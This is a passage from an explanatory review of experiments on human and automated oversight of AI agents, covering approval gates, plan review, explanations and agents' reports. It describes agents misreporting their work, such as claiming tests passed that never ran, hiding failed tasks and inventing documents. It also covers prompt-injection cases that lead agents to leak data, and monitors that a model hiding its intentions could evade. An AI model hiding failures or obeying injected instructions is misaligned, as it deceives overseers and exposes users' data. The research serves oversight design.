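In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the earlier version detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not intend to let it overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what they meant, so human review could add the most in these cases. The 1,053-tester experiment may understate that contribution because its testers were working on somebody else's project.

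Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from the check, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. Showing the check those explanations along with the results of the agent's tool calls made it worse at catching real overreach. Anthropic thinks this is partly because the agent's framing influenced the check's decisions. People at an approval gate usually read the agent's explanation, and often little else. They may not share the software's weakness, but the result fits the prediction that fluent explanations will increase approval of wrong proposals.

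Other companies' checks vary too much for one product's score to represent them all. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compared several on the same tasks and found that they blocked between 2.0 and 84.3 per cent of harmful commands. One blocked at least one command in 87 per cent of tasks but stopped the harmful command in only 9 per cent of dangerous tasks. Another did not distinguish harmful commands from matched harmless ones, blocking 14.7 per cent of the harmful commands and 15.7 per cent of the harmless ones.

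OpenAI's automated reviewer leaves the user very little to decide. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, in which manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The reviewer approved 713 of these requests and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. The reviewer also caught 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act where the reviewer doesn't check.

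In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which shares its title with Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that automated checks are better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. Willison's main worry is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, the setup instructions for a software package might include downloading a second package that steals data. Following the instructions and downloading the second package would both look like normal development work to a person or program reviewing the commands.

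### A harmless step that completes a forbidden plan

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) study this problem at approval gates in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

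Nothing in that request looks wrong. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file has an ordinary name. The request breaks the user's instruction only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Similarly, the charity's manager might approve sending a mailing list to a printing firm without knowing that the file also contains donors' giving histories.

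Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests:

- The bare prompt gave a short description of the next action.
- A more detailed prompt added the exact content of the tool call.
- The full log added the user's original instruction and every earlier event in order of time.
- The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the log, organised by consequence.

For the invoice request, the ledger shows the user's restriction at the top and the exact file and recipient below. Text just above the buttons says that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. This text links to the events that support it, but the person judges whether sending the attachment would break the restriction. Separate monitoring software would supply these facts from a record of what the agent did, not from the agent's own account.

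Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, 20 with each design. Each made 12 decisions, for 960 in total, and half of the requests were dangerous.

| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
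| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People made clearly better decisions when they had more information. Between the bare prompt and the ledger, refusals of dangerous requests rose by 31 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by only 6, so people mostly got better at telling the two apart. This supports the prediction that reviewers do better when they can see evidence as well as a description. But the full log introduced both the history and a reminder of the user's instruction, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

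The benefit of organising the evidence is much less certain. Reviewers approved 29 of 120 dangerous requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Hossain and colleagues hadn't registered this analysis in advance, so it is exploratory. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 dangerous requests with each design, and one sentence may have been too short to explain the chain.

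People using the ledger also approved 7 of 40 requests whose danger was visible in the proposed action itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient.

In this experiment, the ledger's statements were always correct. In a separate test, the monitoring software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other 6. A clear but wrong statement might make a reviewer more confident in approving a bad request than no statement would, much as Manzey's students accepted a diagnosis that the gauges contradicted. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this next.

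The same software could also block actions without asking anyone. In simulated attacks on two small language models, it cut the runs in which the agent did something forbidden from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. With the blocking on, each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. In these tests the software had complete records, which real systems may not provide. When some records were missing and it blocked everything it couldn't judge, the agent completed only 76.7 per cent of the harmless runs. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such uncertain cases to a person, with a statement of what is missing.

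People approving an agent's actions can miss a threat if they don't read the evidence on the screen. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The threat that players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". Players approved this command 64.7 per cent of the time, even though a log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address. They missed only 11.7 per cent of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer.

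### How much rarity explains

These experiments differ greatly in how common danger was:

| Experiment | Share of requests that were dangerous or overreaching | Share of those that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers doing coding work | One per session | 13.6% |
| Browser game | About 34% | About 66% |
| Scripted day, person decides every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Invoice study, bare prompt | 50% | 45.0% |
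| Invoice study, ledger | 50% | 75.8% |

People caught a much smaller share of dangerous requests when there was only one per session, as research on rare targets predicts. Among the other experiments, though, those with a higher share of dangerous requests didn't have higher catch rates. Half of the requests in the invoice study were dangerous, yet its bare prompt had the lowest catch rate of these experiments, probably because it often left out the evidence that people needed.

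People's understanding of their task probably matters as well. The game included warnings about threats, and the volunteers in the invoice study only had to judge requests. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding exercise and didn't know that the study was about their approvals. Even early in a session, when they had seen relatively few harmless prompts, they refused only about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands. They may have been used to clicking "yes" in their everyday work, or may not have thought that looking for danger was part of the task.

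None of these experiments used the same requests while greatly varying the proportion that were dangerous. We would need such an experiment to measure how the rarity of dangerous requests affects people's approval decisions, so we can't yet estimate that effect from the difference between 13.6 and 75.8 per cent.

The higher catch rates also came with many mistaken refusals, which would be hard to sustain in ordinary work. People using the ledger refused 14.2 per cent of harmless requests. If only 2 requests in 1,000 were dangerous, they would make about 140 mistaken refusals for every one or two correct ones. Most reviewers would soon start approving more requests, and would probably let more dangerous ones through. The game's players refused some safe commands even more often, blocking the routine deletion of a project's old build files 45 per cent of the time. Only about a fifth of players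 caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

### Fewer bad actions to catch

Another approach is to have the agent attempt fewer bad actions, rather than make people better at catching them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents that operated live websites, using four oversight strategies. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved.

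The choice of strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people encountered than whether they corrected the ones they saw. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success at stopping such actions didn't improve as much.

This could make plan approval useful even if people remain poor at catching mistakes. As an invented example, suppose an agent would attempt ten harmful actions and its user would stop two. If an agreed plan cut the attempts to five and the user still stopped one in five, four would get through instead of eight. To get the same result without a plan, the user would have to stop six of the ten instead of two.

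At the charity, a plan that told the agent to list possible duplicates and leave couples alone would prevent the worst deletions, but it wouldn't make the manager better at spotting a bad deletion request later. The study doesn't settle how well this works for rare or well-hidden dangers, and with 48 people it could easily have missed moderate differences in how well they corrected the agent.

Chen and colleagues also found that people needed more than the controls to intervene. They had to recognise, while the agent was working, when their judgement was needed. A gate that presents every action in the same kind of prompt does little to help them do this, since a request to delete a customer database looks much like a request to run a test.

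## Experiments on checking an agent's plans, explanations and finished work

A readable plan may help people notice an agent's mistakes, or it may only make them feel sure the work is right. To find out which, experimenters have to measure how often people accept wrong work and how confident they are when they do.

### Editing and trusting a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people with an assistant that wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Everyone did the same six tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight, and the assistant's original plan was flawed for three of them. People said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

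In all four groups, people's trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time. Someone who trusted every plan would score about the same, and most people came close to trusting every plan. Between 75 and 97 per cent of each group judged the plan correctly when it was sound, compared with between 3 and 27 per cent when it was flawed.

The currency task shows the problem most clearly. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both in one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. Of the people who couldn't edit this plan, 80 to 89 per cent trusted it, although it never worked. Those who could edit it had instructions on the format and a button for splitting a step in two, but got the right result only 10 to 13 per cent of the time. One participant who found planning hard wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

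The other two flawed plans are weaker evidence. He and colleagues counted trust in either one as a mistake, but it was not unreasonable to trust the plan for paying off a credit card, because the assistant got the right result with it 78 per cent of the time without human help.

Editing also made good plans worse. The assistant's plan for setting an alarm was sound, and the task succeeded about 92 per cent of the time when people left the plan unchanged, but only about 79 per cent when they could edit it. Joint planning mainly slowed the work in Kaber and Endsley's box task, but here it also led to mistakes, which allowing more time doesn't prevent. Across all six tasks, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and the four groups' success rates didn't differ significantly.

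Approving individual actions helped most in a task about a trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct each action got the right result about 23 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who couldn't. The assistant's error resembles the implementation conflicts that Olson and Sarter's pilots often missed. Someone who approves a good plan and then stops looking can't catch this kind of error, and even with a prompt at every step, more than three-quarters of people let it through.

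People who took part in planning or execution were no better at telling a flawed plan from a sound one than people who did neither. They were also less confident and reported a heavier workload.

The participants were online workers who could earn an extra five pence for each good plan or correct result. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so today's agents would make few of these mistakes. But that doesn't make people better at judging plans, and the remaining flaws will probably be rarer and harder to see.

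### How a sensible process makes a wrong answer convincing

After an agent finishes, a person can check its answer against the trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies of 12 people each. All participants worked for a large technology company, and eight took part in both of the first two studies.

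In the first study, people gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, someone accepted a food order because the log listed three items in the basket, although the browser showed only two.

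The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A short text described the result, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people identified it as wrong 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. The study used different tasks for each design, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of this gap.

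People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote about a wrong answer.

A summary of an agent's steps can be persuasive even when the answer is wrong, because an agent can choose all the right steps and still do one of them badly. Suppose an agent has to find the price of a museum visit on a Saturday. It opens the museum's website, finds the ticket page, reads the price for a Tuesday and multiplies it correctly by the number of visitors. A summary would mention the official website, the ticket page and the multiplication. The reader sees that these are the steps they would have taken and accepts the total. But this comparison only tests whether the agent chose sensible steps, not whether it read the right line.

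The same comparison does work when a step is missing. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never read a review to see whether the reviewer had a child. This fits the prediction that people will catch missing steps more often than wrong details, although the study didn't count the two kinds of error separately. The pilots in Layton's study also judged finished routes by whether they looked fine overall.

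For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original trace, with about five minutes per answer. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

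| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper expresses these differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures a gap in standard deviations. People found errors faster with the new display (*g* = −0.65), but the 95 per cent interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. Overall accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18). The small gain came entirely from people accepting two more right answers. They caught no more errors, but they were more confident about the ones they missed (*g* = 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88).

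With the original trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. That difference disappeared with the new display. An organisation could have used it to catch errors, for example by asking for a second opinion whenever a reviewer's confidence was low. There were only 11 missed errors with each design, so the effect is not established and needs further testing.

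The green ticks beside completed requirements may have caused the extra confidence. The experimenters added them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly described as met still got a tick. A neat display of the agent's own claims may just make those claims easier to believe. By contrast, the ledger that Hossain and colleagues tested used correct statements, and operators did better with displays that showed the planning software's actual reasons and assumptions.

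### Finished code that passes its tests

Programmers can run an agent's code as well as read its trace. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew Python six short tasks each. A coding agent wrote each solution, and participants had to run a set of checks before handing it over. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it was wrong and failed the checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but still passed. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

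People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the experimenters had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases (79 per cent) where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They hadn't simply clicked through. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person got:

| What people did about a silent defect | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
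| Checked something that mattered for this task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more people fixed a defect without following this path. The number of people fell most between checking something and checking something relevant. Many people reran the example they already had, or asked the agent to "check" its code without telling it what to look for.

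One task shows why this wasn't enough. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or running a sensible test of a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Five cases resemble the "looking-but-not-seeing" in Manzey's life-support experiment, because people produced the evidence and didn't see what it meant. But Manzey's students could look up ready-made readings for each fault, while the programmers had to think of the test themselves, and most of them failed at that step. An approval gate that requires "a test" would guarantee very little, because more than nine in ten of these cases would have satisfied it.

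People were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, which agrees with Endsley's point that people judge their own awareness poorly. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative. Those who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking nearly a point higher, out of 5, on the one they caught. These ratings were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because someone who always claimed to be thorough wasn't necessarily more careful than others.

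People also spent longer on the defects they fixed (10.8 minutes) than on those they didn't (5.8 minutes), though some of that time went into the repair. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably predict whether someone would miss a defect.

#### After a visible failure

People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came straight after a visibly failed task, but 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people more careful, and that a single success is enough to undo this.

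The figures don't quite fit that explanation. People who hadn't yet reached the visible failure in that round fixed about 39 per cent of silent defects. If alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about that level, not to 9 per cent. The 9 per cent figure comes from only six people, so it may reflect those individuals more than the intervening task. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

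It also conflicts with Manzey's second experiment, in which the effect of one early failure lasted the whole session. The type of failure may explain the difference. Manzey's students learned that the aid could give a wrong diagnosis, whereas the programmers saw a failure that the checks had caught, which could have taught them to rely on the checks. If so, a team that plants errors among an agent's requests should choose errors that the team's automatic tests miss.

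Feedback may have helped more. After three tasks, people saw which of their solutions were right. They then fixed 51 per cent of silent defects in the second half, up from 28 per cent in the first. More of their checks were relevant, and they were better at recognising what the results meant, though they didn't check more often. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could account for some of this improvement.

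#### Skill and experience

People who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Using an agent every day apparently doesn't teach people to check its work. Parasuraman and Manzey similarly reported that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency.

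Knowledge of the work seemed to help, which is more encouraging than what the classic studies found about expertise. But even the advanced programmers missed more than two in five defects in functions short enough to fit on a screen.

The experiment may be too pessimistic, partly because people had little reason to care about the code, and some said so. The result also depended heavily on which defects the experimenters chose, since people fixed 75 per cent of the billing errors and 8 per cent of those in a task called Conflicts. But the experiment is probably too optimistic in another respect, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and people tend to miss defects more often when they are rarer.

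### When an explanation helps

Agents usually explain their work, and a good explanation should help a reviewer decide whether to accept it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by asking 308 people eight difficult factual questions each. People saw answers from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

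The results are easier to apply to an approval gate if we count rejections:

| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Adding an explanation made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Adding sources made people reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, and was the only addition that clearly helped them tell the two apart. People rejected few wrong answers in all conditions, partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong by themselves.

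People rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones, at about 5.5 out of 7 when there were no sources. Some explanations even contradicted their answers. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People did better with explanations like this, rejecting 30 per cent of the answers compared with 17 per cent when the explanation was consistent. But they accepted the other 70 per cent, which they could have disproved from the text in front of them.

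Sources probably help because they make an answer easy to check. Someone who would never research a question from scratch might click on a link. People who clicked rejected 37 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 24 per cent when they had links but didn't open any. They also spent about an extra minute per question. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

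When an answer was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit. An approval gate that opens with a fluent paragraph and lists the changed files below it may have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, but didn't test this. Their sources were also real and mostly accurate. A link to a summary that the agent itself wrote would be far less useful.

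A newer experiment fits this account. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which explanations didn't make people rely more on wrong answers. Participants also had the underlying evidence, and often used it to recognize when a persuasive explanation was misleading.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied the opposite case, in which people can't check the answers. They showed high-school graduates answers to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. Four of the five groups, each with 25 people, also saw some kind of explanation. The rejection rates below are derived from the paper's accuracy figures.

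| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47% | 39% |
| Model's full reasoning | 45% | 24% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 48% | 35% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 42% | 25% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 32% |

The full reasoning and the one-sided argument mostly led people to accept more answers. Arguments on both sides helped people most in catching wrong answers, and people also rejected fewer right answers than with no explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that this was the only format that improved people's judgement. That is too strong, because people who saw the full reasoning were right just as often overall, at 60.4 per cent. For a gate, though, catching wrong answers usually matters more than accepting right ones. The gain of 6 percentage points is small, so it needs a larger experiment to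 confirm it.

If the result holds up, the prediction that fluent explanations make reviewers more likely to approve wrong proposals needs an exception for explanations that include arguments against the proposal. Those arguments would at least give the reviewer something specific to look for.

Making people more suspicious isn't a good substitute. *PaperTrail* (2026), a paper on showing the evidence behind AI answers, cites experiments in which marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer made people rely less on wrong answers. But these measures often slowed people down, and they didn't reliably help people rely on the AI when they should.

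All these studies used questions with a right answer, and an agent's action can be harder to judge. But their results match those of Hossain's invoice experiment, in which people made better decisions when they had more evidence. Together, the findings suggest that an explanation is most useful when it shows reviewers where to look, and that it can do harm if it gives them a reason to skip checking.

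### Keeping the skill that checking needs

Evidence is little use to someone who can't interpret it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers who learn with an AI assistant end up knowing less. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

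The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. The group with the assistant didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with it.

The gap between the groups was largest on questions about debugging. Finding out why code is wrong is also the skill a reviewer most needs. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI did better because they ran into more errors and had to solve them, which fits Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without practice.

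Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39 per cent. The four who kept asking it to fix or verify their code averaged 24 per cent and were also the slowest. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent, about as well as the group without AI. The two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions.

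Results from other trials are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both, people who used the AI for explanations or hints did better than those who had it produce the answer, but again, people chose how to use it.

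Approving an agent's finished work is closer to having it produce the answer. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents than with their chat assistant, because users don't even have to think about what to ask. Casner's results suggest that reviewers could counter this by working out what a change should do before reading the agent's version, but busy reviewers may not have time.

Casner tested how well experienced pilots had kept their skills, whereas Shen and Tamkin studied programmers learning something new, so their results are more relevant to Bainbridge's worry about later generations. Their experiment lasted about an hour and tested people straight afterwards, so it can't show what happens over years of work. It also measured debugging with a quiz. In *Looks Fine to Me*, better programmers caught more of the agent's errors, so people who learn less will probably catch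 fewer. Confirming that would require training people with and without AI and then having both groups review an agent's work.

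## Measurements of how fully agents report their plans and actions

In many of these experiments, people judged an agent's work from the agent's own account of it. A language-model agent writes both its plan and its report, whereas engineers design a cockpit display separately from the autopilot.

If an agent's account of its plans and actions is incomplete or wrong, even a careful reader can approve something they should have rejected. Several teams have therefore tested whether these accounts are complete and accurate, rather than how well people review them.

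### Three records of the same work

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code accounted for 83 per cent of the sessions, and the study covers only coding.

Most sessions left a log of tool calls, which the software around the agent records automatically, and a report, which is the agent's last message to the user. In about half of them, the agent had also stated a plan, either in a task list or in passing. To compare prose with tool calls, the researchers sorted every step into one of six types, such as reading, writing or running a command, and represented each record as a sequence of these types.

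They compared the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R) using the longest common subsequence (LCS), the largest number of steps that two sequences share in the same order, ignoring other steps in between. |P| and |R| are the numbers of steps in the plan and the report.

- **Omission** is the share of logged actions that the report doesn't mention.
- **Divergence** is the share of the plan that the agent didn't carry out in the planned order: 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|.
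- **Repair** is how much better the report matches the plan than the log: LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|. It runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose the charity's agent plans to read the donor records, delete the duplicates, run a check and send the letter. It takes eight actions. It reads the records, reads the list of duplicates, deletes 352 records, reads the error message, detaches the tax receipts, deletes the other 60, opens the letter and sends it. It never runs the check. It then reports, "I deleted the duplicates, ran the check and sent the letter."

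| Measure | Charity case | Average in real sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 | 0.906 |
| Divergence | 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 | 0.357 |
| Repair | 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33 | 0.105 |

The report matches the plan perfectly, but it claims a check that never happened and leaves out the receipts.

### What reports leave out

On average, reports mentioned 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions, or about one in eleven. This figure overstates the problem, because each claim in a report could match only one action. If an agent wrote that it had renamed a function in all 30 files, that would count as mentioning one edit. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so a report of that length on such a session could mention at most 7 per cent of the actions, however honest it was. Most readers also don't need to know about every file the agent opened.

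Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't give a separate omission rate for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a whole folder or overwriting a project's history. That rate would be more useful to a reviewer than the overall score, because these actions matter most. They made up only 0.3 per cent of the tool calls, so a report could mention all or none of them and hardly change the overall score.

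They also asked a language model to work out, from the report alone, how many actions of each type were in the log. It scored 0.20 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed actions and wrong guesses. They had told the model not to fill in steps that a competent agent would probably have taken, so an experienced developer might do somewhat better.

False claims are more serious than omissions, but they proved harder to measure. When simple rules couldn't match a claim to the log, the researchers had a language model decide whether any action supported it. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with only 56 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model accepted 37 claims that the human coder rejected and rejected only 7 that the coder accepted.

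The researchers therefore concluded only that the true share of unsupported claims is probably higher than the model's estimate of 35 per cent. This failure doesn't undermine the omission result in the same way, because a lenient checker would make reports look more complete than they were.

The failed check is also a reason for caution about using a model to compare an agent's report with its log. The checker's mistakes mostly favoured the agent, which is the dangerous kind of error for a reviewer. However, the checker was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

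Among the claims checked by hand, one agent reported that all tests passed when it had searched the test files but not run any. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared server, but its log contained no push. About a third of all claims described an outcome, such as a fixed bug, rather than a particular action. A log can't prove that a bug is gone, but it can show whether the agent ran anything that would have tested the fix.

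### What approving a plan once covers

Agents abandoned an average of 27.7 per cent of their planned steps. This estimate misses some departures from the plan because it compares only the type of action, so an agent that planned to edit one file and edited a different one would count as following its plan. It also counts some steps as abandoned that the agent never proposed. A language model extracted the planned steps from the agent's prose, and a hand check found that about a fifth of them weren't there.

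Even an agent that follows its plan takes many actions that the plan doesn't mention. The median plan had six steps, and the median session had about ten times as many actions. The plan also changes as the agent learns more. In 535 sessions, the agent wrote both a task list and plans in prose, and the two overlapped little, with an average F1 of 0.28. The list usually came early and followed the user's request. The prose came later, after the agent had read the code, and covered the next few steps. Someone who approves a plan once, at the start, usually sees only the early version.

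Diverging from a plan isn't necessarily a fault. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in 1987 that people use plans as a resource while they improvise, and make their actions look orderly afterwards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that divergence didn't predict whether a developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95 per cent interval 0.74 to 1.35). A gate that stopped the agent at every divergence would therefore probably interrupt a lot of harmless replanning.

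The result is weaker evidence that departures are safe. Developers correct only the problems they notice, and a report that reads like the original plan gives them little reason to look. Some harms, such as sending data to the wrong place, also leave no code to correct.

Reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. Median repair was zero, and repair was positive in 39 per cent of sessions. Reports followed the log when the agent kept to its plan, but leaned towards the plan when the agent departed from it. Repair rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55.

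Part of this pattern comes from the formula. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains every step of the plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. Repair can therefore be above zero only when the agent departs from the plan. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three records, but this doesn't remove the problem. Pairing each plan and log with a report from another session would show how much of the correlation the formula alone produces. The formula doesn't explain why, in the sessions with the greatest divergence, reports typically matched the abandoned plan better than the log. Logs are usually much longer than plans, so a report should match them more easily.

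If the drift is real, a report that matches the approved plan is weak evidence that the agent followed the plan. The charity's manager would read that the agent had done the approved deletion, check and letter, but not that it had skipped the check and altered tax records. To find that out, the manager would need to compare the plan with the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software do this by showing which planned steps have a matching action and which actions were not in the plan.

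An overseer can reasonably approve the aim and main limits once, then give separate approval for particular kinds of action. On average, there was about one hard-to-undo command for every five of these sessions, so requiring approval for such commands would produce few requests. It would still miss other irreversible actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

### Agents that hide a failure

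A report can also make failed work look successful. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, call this "upward deception", after employees who hide bad news from their managers. In their definition, Φ is 1 if a task appears to have succeeded and 0 if it appears to have failed. Deception occurs when

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(actions, goal)

so that someone reading the report would think the task had succeeded, but someone who saw the actions would know it had failed. The definition doesn't require any intention to mislead. For a reviewer who sees only the report, the result is the same either way.

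The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks that an agent couldn't properly complete, with instructions that never encouraged lying. GPT-5 judged whether each final answer disclosed the problem.

| What went wrong | Average share of answers that hid it | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the information needed | 76.4% | 55–90% |
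| The file was unreadable, and the agent used a similarly named one | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading a document | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| The document to download didn't exist | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In 45 per cent of tasks where the document didn't exist, agents invented one and saved it under the requested name, without any sign that it was made up. GPT-5 also often wrote substitute files but labelled them as synthetic, which counted as honest.

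These rates come from impossible tasks and would be far too high as estimates for ordinary work. Some instructions also required the agent to choose from a list or reply in a fixed format, which left little room for honesty. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of hidden failures fell from 88–95 per cent to 48–73 per cent. An approval form that accepts only "done" or "not done" might also increase hidden failures.

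Telling the same three models not to guess and to report any problem also lowered their rates, from 64–83 per cent to 25–50 per cent. Such an instruction is clearly worth adding, but a reviewer couldn't rely on it.

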